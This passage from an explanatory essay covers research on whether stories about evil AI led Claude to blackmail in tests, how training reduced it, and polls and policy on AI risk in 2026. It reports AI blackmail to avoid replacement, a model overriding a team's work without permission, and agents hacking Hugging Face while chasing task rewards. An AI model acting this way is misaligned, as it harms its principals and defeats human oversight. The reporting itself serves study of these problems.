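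The researchers also ran a scaled-down version of their safety training on a smaller model. Misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggests that the training was too weak to fix the problem but did not cause it. The result is less useful for judging possible spillover from other training, because these runs focused on harmlessness, not on finishing tasks. OpenAI traced much of its agents' misconduct in July 2026 to rewards for finishing tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

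The researchers then took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on invented stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them specifically about blackmail. After the same conversation training, it misbehaved less than a model that had not been trained on the stories. The stories about AI in a model's training can therefore affect how it acts in these tests.

That doesn't show that bad stories caused the blackmail, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. A direct test would be to pretrain a version of Claude without science fiction and see whether it still blackmailed people. The researchers' evidence is less direct, and they write only that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

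### Training on reasons and on better stories

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical to reach its goal, in situations like those in the tests. Average misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, misconduct fell to about 3%.

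A set of examples less similar to the tests worked as well with far less text. In these examples, a person faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. One person, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks how much of the network automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but leaves the decision to the people who run the grid. After practising giving advice, the model also behaved better when it faced a dilemma of its own. Because the examples did not resemble the tests, the improvement is more likely to carry over to situations nobody has thought of testing.

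In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. With a large set of these documents and an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers do not know whether those details matter or whether any story about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

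They also found that a model gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and about its own. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn to describe its intended character well without fully adopting it.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score of zero on the blackmail test. In the footnotes, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly above zero, though well under 1%, and that newer models may have read about the test in pretraining. The test had been public for nearly a year, so a model might avoid blackmail because it recognises Kyle Johnson and his affair. Anthropic had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the test, which makes their results less informative. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar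 situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did.

A perfect score on one test also does not show that a model will behave well in other situations. Claude Opus 4.6 has such a score, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated research project in which the model blocked or changed the team's work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team what it had done. The researchers were looking for such failures, so the figure does not show how often Claude overrides people in ordinary use.

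### Writing about AI or science fiction?

Both studies found that developers can improve a model's conduct by giving it good examples to read. They provide much less evidence about the effect of science fiction. Tice and colleagues used documents about bad conduct that mixed fiction with invented research papers and news, and their filter removed both fact and fiction. A model could have learned about AI blackmail from a novel, a newspaper or a paper warning developers about the danger. It could also have learned about blackmail from the many stories and court reports about people blackmailing each other.

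The studies also had different results when they used fiction as a remedy. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of stories, one of which was old books rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. The stories helped much less than documents that described exactly how an AI should act in a crisis. Much of a story is about scenery and other characters, and a small model may not be able to apply its lesson to a question about deceiving developers. Anthropic's stories did help, perhaps because its models were more capable or because the stories described the AI's reasons and state of mind, but neither study tested these explanations.

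### How a hypothesis became a cause

Anthropic published its findings on 8 May 2026 and summarised them on X. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* quotes the summary, in which the company said it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This was already a stronger claim than the one in the technical account, which presents that origin as probable and mostly reports experiments on correcting the behaviour.

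News reports went further. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had "traced" the problem to such text. It also said that stories of AI as an existential risk could provoke extreme reactions in models, which Anthropic's experiments had not tested. The full headline of Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026) gives science fiction as the reason, but the article calls this a hypothesis. Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), for Euronews, opens more cautiously than its headline, saying that Anthropic thinks it has found the reason. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) is also more cautious in its text, which includes the words "most likely".

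The headlines also left out half of Anthropic's explanation, that its own safety training had failed to correct what the model learned in pretraining. Without that half, the blame falls on whoever wrote the stories. In *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, Thubron (2026) reports that Elon Musk replied to the company, "So it was Yud's fault?", referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Musk added, "Maybe me too," having given similar warnings himself.

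Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* criticises the company for blaming the rest of humanity for a fault in its own product. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic admitted that its training was inadequate. But the main point is sound, since Anthropic, not the novelists, decided to train Claude on their books and put it in charge of an email account.

### Filtering, adding and writing differently

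If text about AI influences models, developers could remove the harmful part before pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that this helped, but their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including material that few people would call harmful. In a later stage of training, it removed a news report about a public discussion of military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. They deliberately made the filter broad for the experiment and do not recommend it for commercial models. A more careful filter would remove less, but someone would still have to decide which negative writing about AI to exclude.

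Filtering may also remove information a model needs. On personality tests, the filtered model's answers were closer to random, probably because its training data contained little about how an AI is supposed to behave. People also want AI systems to help them detect fraud and find faults in other AI systems, which is difficult for a model trained without any text about deception. The case for filtering is stronger when the text would help a model evade its developers, such as a detailed account of how they monitor its reasoning.

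Adding good examples worked better than filtering in the experiments, and it left the rest of the text alone. Doing both helped little more. After post-training, the share of bad choices was 7% with both methods and 9% with good examples alone. Tice and colleagues produced about a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples for only roughly $500. Models trained on them scored two to four percentage points lower on average on general tests of ability.

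This remedy also has less visible drawbacks. Some of the documents are invented news articles and research papers, so training on them teaches a model about events that never happened. Anthropic tried to limit this by telling the model that wrote its documents not to make up facts about the wider world. The method also works for whatever values a developer chooses, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that someone with bad intentions could use it to give a model bad values.

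The remaining suggestion is that people should write different stories. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026), Ed Finn, who studies science fiction and its influence on technology, discusses the "imagination diet" of AI models. He points out that they have been trained on thousands of frightening tales built on the same few myths. More varied fiction about AI would be welcome for human readers too, but as a safety measure it is slow and uncertain, and the existing stories would remain. A developer can produce millions of documents about well-behaved AI without relying on novelists.

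It would be worse if researchers and journalists stopped writing about AI misconduct for fear that models would learn it. People know about the blackmail because Anthropic published it, and they know how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because investigators wrote a detailed report. The evidence that such writing harms models is modest, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment a small amount of good material outweighed all the gloomy text on the ordinary web. Developers can also leave safety reports out of the training text without withholding them from the public. They will miss some of this material because news sites and forums repeat the details of well-known tests, so researchers may have to keep part of a test private to keep it out of the training text.

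## How stories and warnings affect opinion and policy

People who worry about the influence of AI stories tend to claim that the stories give people their mental images of AI, change what they believe about it, and change what governments do. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone can picture a killer robot whenever AI comes up and still find the idea silly, and millions of people can fear a technology without any parliament passing a law about it. The same distinctions apply to warnings from scientists and executives that AI could kill everyone, which reached a very large audience in 2026.

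### Pictures of AI

In the spring of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin asked 1,222 people for one word to describe AI. The sample roughly matched the US population in age, education and gender. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports that 36.7% answered with a robot or android, and only 20.4% with a technology that already existed, such as computers or speech recognition. Another 11% named a future technology, often a character such as HAL 9000 or R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. By Pew's 2026 survey, chatbots had replaced many of these images.

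People did not necessarily believe the images of AI they had in mind. Given a list of images of AI in entertainment, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. When asked what AI could do, only 228 thought it could take over the world, while 624 thought it could replace human jobs. Nearly half of those who rated the *Terminator* films called their AI unrealistic.

The researchers also showed film clips to small groups of students and staff. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and this person expected it to look nothing like the films. The participant described something closer to Bostrom's paperclip machine than to Skynet, in which a system that was very clever in one way and "extremely stupid in another" would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

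Films can also give people a clearer idea of an unfamiliar machine, though not necessarily an accurate one. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots afterward than people who watched a different film. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that decades of science fiction have reinforced people's habit of treating AI systems as if they had human minds.

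In July 2026, within days of the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, people were comparing the event with films and calling 22 July "Skynet Day". In the Associated Press article *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) recall HAL reading the astronauts' lips and the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* working out how to open a door. They add that nothing like Skynet exists yet.

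Comparing OpenAI's agents to Skynet conveys that software did something its makers had not foreseen, but it misleads people about the cause. Skynet fights to survive, whereas most of the agents were trying to pass a test. People who took the Terminator films as a guide would look for a machine that had become self-aware, and might overlook the role of impossible tasks and weak barriers.

Officials also use images from science fiction. Kellman and Bahr recount that in 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US military, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum". Whether or not he thought the films were realistic, the name gave him a useful way to describe the possibility that machines would be able to make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on rules for them.

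### What stories do to beliefs

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can kill without a person making the decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using films to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation and described the results on Good Authority, a political science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about such weapons and checked whether the name "killer robots" changed the answers. They also asked everyone which hit films and series from a list they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons, so that they would have science fiction in mind.

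Neither the name nor the reminder changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. When people explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. In an earlier analysis, Carpenter also found that the name made no difference to public support for a ban, though it seemed to affect media coverage of the campaign. She concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

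The effect of the reminder on heavy viewers is the most informative of these results, because the researchers controlled who received the reminder. The difference between heavy viewers and everyone else is weaker evidence, since people who choose to watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in many ways. The experiment also tested only a reminder, because most American adults grew up with stories about dangerous robots and Young and Carpenter could not compare them with people who had never encountered such stories. If these stories have slightly influenced nearly everyone over a lifetime, a survey like this would not detect it.

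Nader and colleagues looked for the influence of entertainment in a different way and also found little. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. Among those who thought entertainment showed AI realistically, 24% believed a takeover was possible, compared with 19% of those who thought it unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report this link as statistically significant, but with groups of 455 and 175 people, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. It is also unclear which belief came first, because someone who already expects a takeover may therefore find *The Terminator* realistic. The people who found entertainment realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future.

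Questioning the same people more than once is a better way to detect influence. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did this with a nationally representative American panel in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Following technology news predicted later changes in people's support for AI. Watching science fiction predicted such changes only in combination with other factors, such as how much news people followed.

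Brewer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that may help explain this. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw menacing images, such as Skynet, with text about technology getting out of control, and highest among those who saw harmless images with text about progress. A frightening picture may therefore matter most when it comes with an argument that fits it. But Obozintsev found in her experiments that similar texts did little to change opinions, even though killer robots from films seemed to give people a foundation for understanding AI.

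### Reading about extinction

Critics of extinction warnings fear that such warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent.

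Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed some of these ratings.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
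| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms, from 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, from 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Researchers who test many hypotheses will find some apparent effects by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, only the increases of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 remained statistically significant. The headlines therefore made people think AI was more capable of existential harm and, in one experiment, of immediate harm too. The fall of 0.42, which is the best evidence for distraction, only just missed the usual threshold for significance, but the larger experiment in June found no such fall. In that experiment, every group, including those who had just read about extinction, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

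These effects are small, and because participants gave their ratings just after reading a handful of headlines, the experiments cannot show what years of news coverage would do. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

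Longer exposure to the argument can change people's estimates, at least among those who choose to hear it. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares how likely 89 people thought it was, before and after the event, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

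The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which was only one step up among the seven ranges people could choose from, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, or they may not yet have known the best replies.

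The audience was friendly, since 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group and no follow-up poll weeks later, about half of those who attended are missing from the comparison, and Soares helped write the study of his own talk. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

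Warnings can also convince people without getting them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and see no connection between the warnings and their own lives. Drawing on tests of messages with 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, which make people more concerned about AI. Some of the authors work in campaigning and so have a practical interest in what works. If they are right, talk of extinction is unlikely to draw attention away from present harms, because people already find those harms more compelling.

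### WarGames and the directive

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games connects to a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the weekend it came out. On 8 June, he described the plot at length to cabinet members and congressmen at a White House meeting and asked, "Could something like this really happen?" The country's most senior military officer came back a week later and told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in an oral history by MEL Magazine.

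The White House issued its *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), a directive usually known as NSDD-145, fifteen months after the question. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents this as one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. That article and MEL Magazine's account both rely on Kaplan, so they do not independently confirm each other.

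The film probably prompted the president to ask the question, and it may have made officials act sooner. There is less reason to think it determined the policy. Officials could confirm the danger within a week, so some of them must already have known about it. The directive begins with advances in microelectronics, which were bringing telecommunications and computers together and creating security problems regardless of the film.

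The government had also been working on related problems for years. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2012) describes a directive, secret until 2011, that ordered a plan to protect the privacy of everyone who used public telecommunications. NSDD-145 (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists) also directs officials to coordinate with an earlier directive on national security telecommunications.

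The choice of author probably shaped the directive more than *WarGames* did. Kaplan (2016) writes that Donald Latham, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), was the directive's main author. It put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computer networks, including those of businesses and private individuals. Nothing in the film's plot suggests giving the NSA that role. The agency's job was to intercept foreign communications, and the law barred it from spying on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who cared strongly about civil liberties, therefore got Congress to pass a law overriding the directive.

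Reagan also acted on only one of the film's two warnings. The teenager can break in because security is poor, but the computer then tries to fire real missiles because it does not distinguish a game from a war. Wiener had written about a similar problem in 1960. Reagan asked about the break-in, and his directive was about protecting computers and communications.

People remember *WarGames* because a president acted after watching it, but nobody records the films that presidents watched without acting. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, points out that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely check it against observations of how policy is made. She interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their events. Such work can trace who used a story and for what purpose, but it cannot show what would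 have happened without the story.

### The dispute over warnings

In 2023, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. Hoes and Gilardi cite them for the argument that talk of extinction diverts attention from demonstrated harms and suits the interests of technology companies. Such talk could impress investors by making a company's product seem very powerful. It may also lead lawmakers to focus on hypothetical future systems and leave the company's present ones unregulated.

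People who give these warnings answer that the danger is real. If they are right, it would be wrong to keep quiet just because a company might benefit from the publicity, and present harms would not make the danger smaller. This reply depends on the argument for loss of control, which is uncertain but serious enough to discuss. If someone gains from a claim, that is a reason to check it carefully, but it does not make the claim false.

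*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a more detailed reply. For each effect that critics attribute to talk of extinction, it asks whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in AI rose along with the warnings, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and faster development then made people more worried. Even if the warnings brought in some investment, more money for AI does not by itself make people forget about bias or fraud. The paper adds that companies pay close attention to immediate harms that could damage their brands.

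This reply shows that the critics have not proved their case, but it does not prove them wrong, and the experiments on headlines cannot do so either. A foundation's staff may care about both biased hiring software and extinction, yet have money for only one programme. A legislator may tell a pollster that both matter, then hold hearings only on the more exciting one. To test the critics' claim, researchers would have to compare budgets, grants, hearings and draft laws before and after warnings became prominent, and separate the effect of the warnings from that of AI's rapid progress.

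Stories about superintelligence could plausibly distract from other risks without changing anyone's survey answers. One interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarked that books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories, which make the subject very easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. A committee looking for witnesses and headlines might well favour the easier subject. But some rules would help with both kinds of harm. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents and admit outside inspectors could reveal a biased system as well as a disobedient one.

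### Warnings and rules from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not ask governments for any particular law. According to Kestin and Soares, the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the subject came up in the White House and Downing Street that year, and that the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November.

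The warnings reached far more people in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X. The post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported him and wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the odds at over 10% within a decade and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

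Researchers and the public may understand such a number differently. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can express great uncertainty about something that has never happened. Most other people would treat it like a one-in-ten chance that an aeroplane will crash, and would refuse to board. Neither response is foolish, because the figure is not based on a record of past disasters, as an estimate for an aeroplane might be, but someone who sincerely believes it has a strong reason to stop.

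Some people called Hubinger's post "fear marketing" because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a value of up to $2 trillion. His and Coxon's actions don't fit that explanation well. Telling future shareholders that the company has no plan for its most dangerous product is unlikely to help sell shares, and Coxon left before his stake in Anthropic had vested, according to NDTV. Axios also notes that prominent figures in AI had been giving similar estimates for years. A company can still profit from a sincere warning, especially if customers conclude that the company is powerful and unusually honest.

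On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it moves, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. The other two proposals were harder because they needed rivals and governments to agree. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

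Within two days of the essay, President Donald Trump had dismissed the idea of guardrails for AI and said that the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for his colleagues.

On 29 September, Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

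In this case, the warnings mostly did not lead to binding rules. The president went from mocking guardrails to signing an agreement about controls in roughly two weeks, but the government gained no new power to make a company stop. It is also hard to say how much of this change the warnings caused, because the attack on Hugging Face had given politicians a real incident to respond to, and OpenAI had already paused some of its own training.

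Critics could see the accord as confirmation that warnings of catastrophe lead to promises that companies find comfortable. But the companies were not the only obstacle to stronger measures, because the president openly opposed restrictions. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), though that call does not show what it would accept in an actual law.

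Binding rules did come from New York, whose RAISE Act covers developers of the most advanced models and takes effect in January 2027. But according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state had settled the law by April 2026, which was five months before Coxon resigned.

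## What the public and AI researchers fear

On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, pollsters for ABC News and the Washington Post found that only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The pollsters had asked different questions, which probably explains most of the difference.

### How the question changes the answer

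Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of people were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". ABC's pollsters asked people to rate the risk of several possible consequences of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share who rated each one a high risk.

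Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that in a poll for Politico, 17% of adults thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the lowest figure, which is the share of registered voters who thought extinction was likely.

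| Question, in substance | Who answered, and when in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Adults, September | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| How great is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October | 33% a high risk |
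| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | 27% likely |

A person who thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that AI will wipe out humanity could honestly say that she is somewhat concerned, since "could potentially" covers almost any chance. She might call the risk moderate but probably not high, and she would have to say that extinction is unlikely. With the same belief, she would therefore count towards the two larger figures in the table but not the two smaller ones.

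The autumn polls are much closer on the strongest answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned. In Politico's, 37% saw a significant risk or thought destruction almost certain, and in ABC's, 33% saw a high risk. So about a third of American adults seem to seriously fear extinction, and another quarter to a third think it possible enough to worry about. The Argument's 27% is a little lower, perhaps because "likely" is a stronger word than "high risk", because voters differ from other adults, or because the poll predated the attack on Hugging Face.

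People also tend to accept claims when they read them one at a time. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in which 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If more than half also expected AI to destroy humanity, at least one person in ten must have held both views. The two views are compatible, since a machine less intelligent than humans could do great damage if someone put it in charge of weapons. But some of these people probably agreed with each claim just because it sounded plausible.

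Offering a middle option can also change whether a poll finds that most Americans think AI is bad. In ABC's poll, 57% of people said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a question that also let people say AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Just over half chose that answer, and only 39% said AI does more harm than good.

These questions don't measure how much the fear matters to people. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. About 2% of all voters thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two, while a quarter thought it was likely but did not. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data for The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that their views could then shift quickly.

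People may also leave AI off such lists because they feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". He then said he could do nothing to control AI. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

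### Extinction among other fears

The ABC poll is useful for ranking fears because people judged them all on the same scale. Extinction came last of the five risks that The Pulse of NH lists.

| Share who see a high risk of | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | over half | over half | over half |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% | over half | over half | over half |
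| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

It isn't surprising that hacking came first, since AI agents had broken into a real company three months earlier and criminals break into computers all the time. The third fear, losing the ability to decide things for oneself, is more unusual. Nearly twice as many people saw a high risk of this as of extinction, though it would involve no attack and would be hard to notice as it happened.

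More people worry about humans using AI to do deliberate harm than about AI doing it on its own. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that more people worried about human users, although most worried about AI acting on its own as well.

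By American standards, the parties differ only modestly in how much they fear that AI will destroy humanity. In Politico's poll, 17% of people on each side of the 2024 vote thought it almost certainly would. When those who saw a significant risk are included, the figures are 43% on the left and 34% on the right. ABC found a 16-point gap on extinction. Both gaps are smaller than the 30-point gap on inequality, which the parties already argued about before AI. Party seems to matter more on what to do about AI. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Yet most people in both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

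The youngest adults are now among the most negative about AI. In ABC's poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Young adults use chatbots far more than older people do, so unfamiliarity can't explain this. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), adults under 30 largely expect AI to make human connection and creativity harder to find, and are as likely to say chatbots hurt their own creativity as help it.

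People in Britain ranked their fears in a similar way several years before ChatGPT. For *Scary Robots*, published in 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about intelligent machines. People rated each from 1 to 10 for how worrying or exciting it was, and again for how likely it was to come true. Some 45% were clearly concerned that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", the survey's version of the uprising, and 30% thought this likely. More people, 51%, were concerned that they would come to rely too much on machines, which would replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. The same share were concerned that people would prefer AI's company to each other's.

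The levels are not comparable with the American ones, because a computer could become more powerful than people without killing anyone. The statement about reliance also contained three separate worries, and Cave and colleagues admit that it overlapped with the one about preferring AI's company. But in both countries, more people worried about dependence than about machines overpowering or destroying humanity.

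The British survey also recorded some unprompted fear. Before showing people the eight statements, the researchers asked them to describe AI as they would to a friend. About 8% expressed anxiety, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". Later in the survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, including one who wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

### Whether the summer of 2026 changed opinion

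Since 2021, Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew has kept the wording the same, so the results can be compared over time. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
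| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all the increase came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is the obvious explanation, though the timing alone does not prove it. Since 2023, overall concern has hardly changed, but it has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

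In Gallup's surveys, by contrast, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. For a while, people may have become somewhat more willing to credit AI with benefits without feeling less uneasy about it. The two series are similar for young adults, however. In Gallup's survey, 47% of adults under 30 now see more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

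Pew conducted its latest survey from 22 to 28 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it shows opinion before the summer's incidents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* also found steady opinion. In June and July, 39% of Americans expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade, the same as in the spring.

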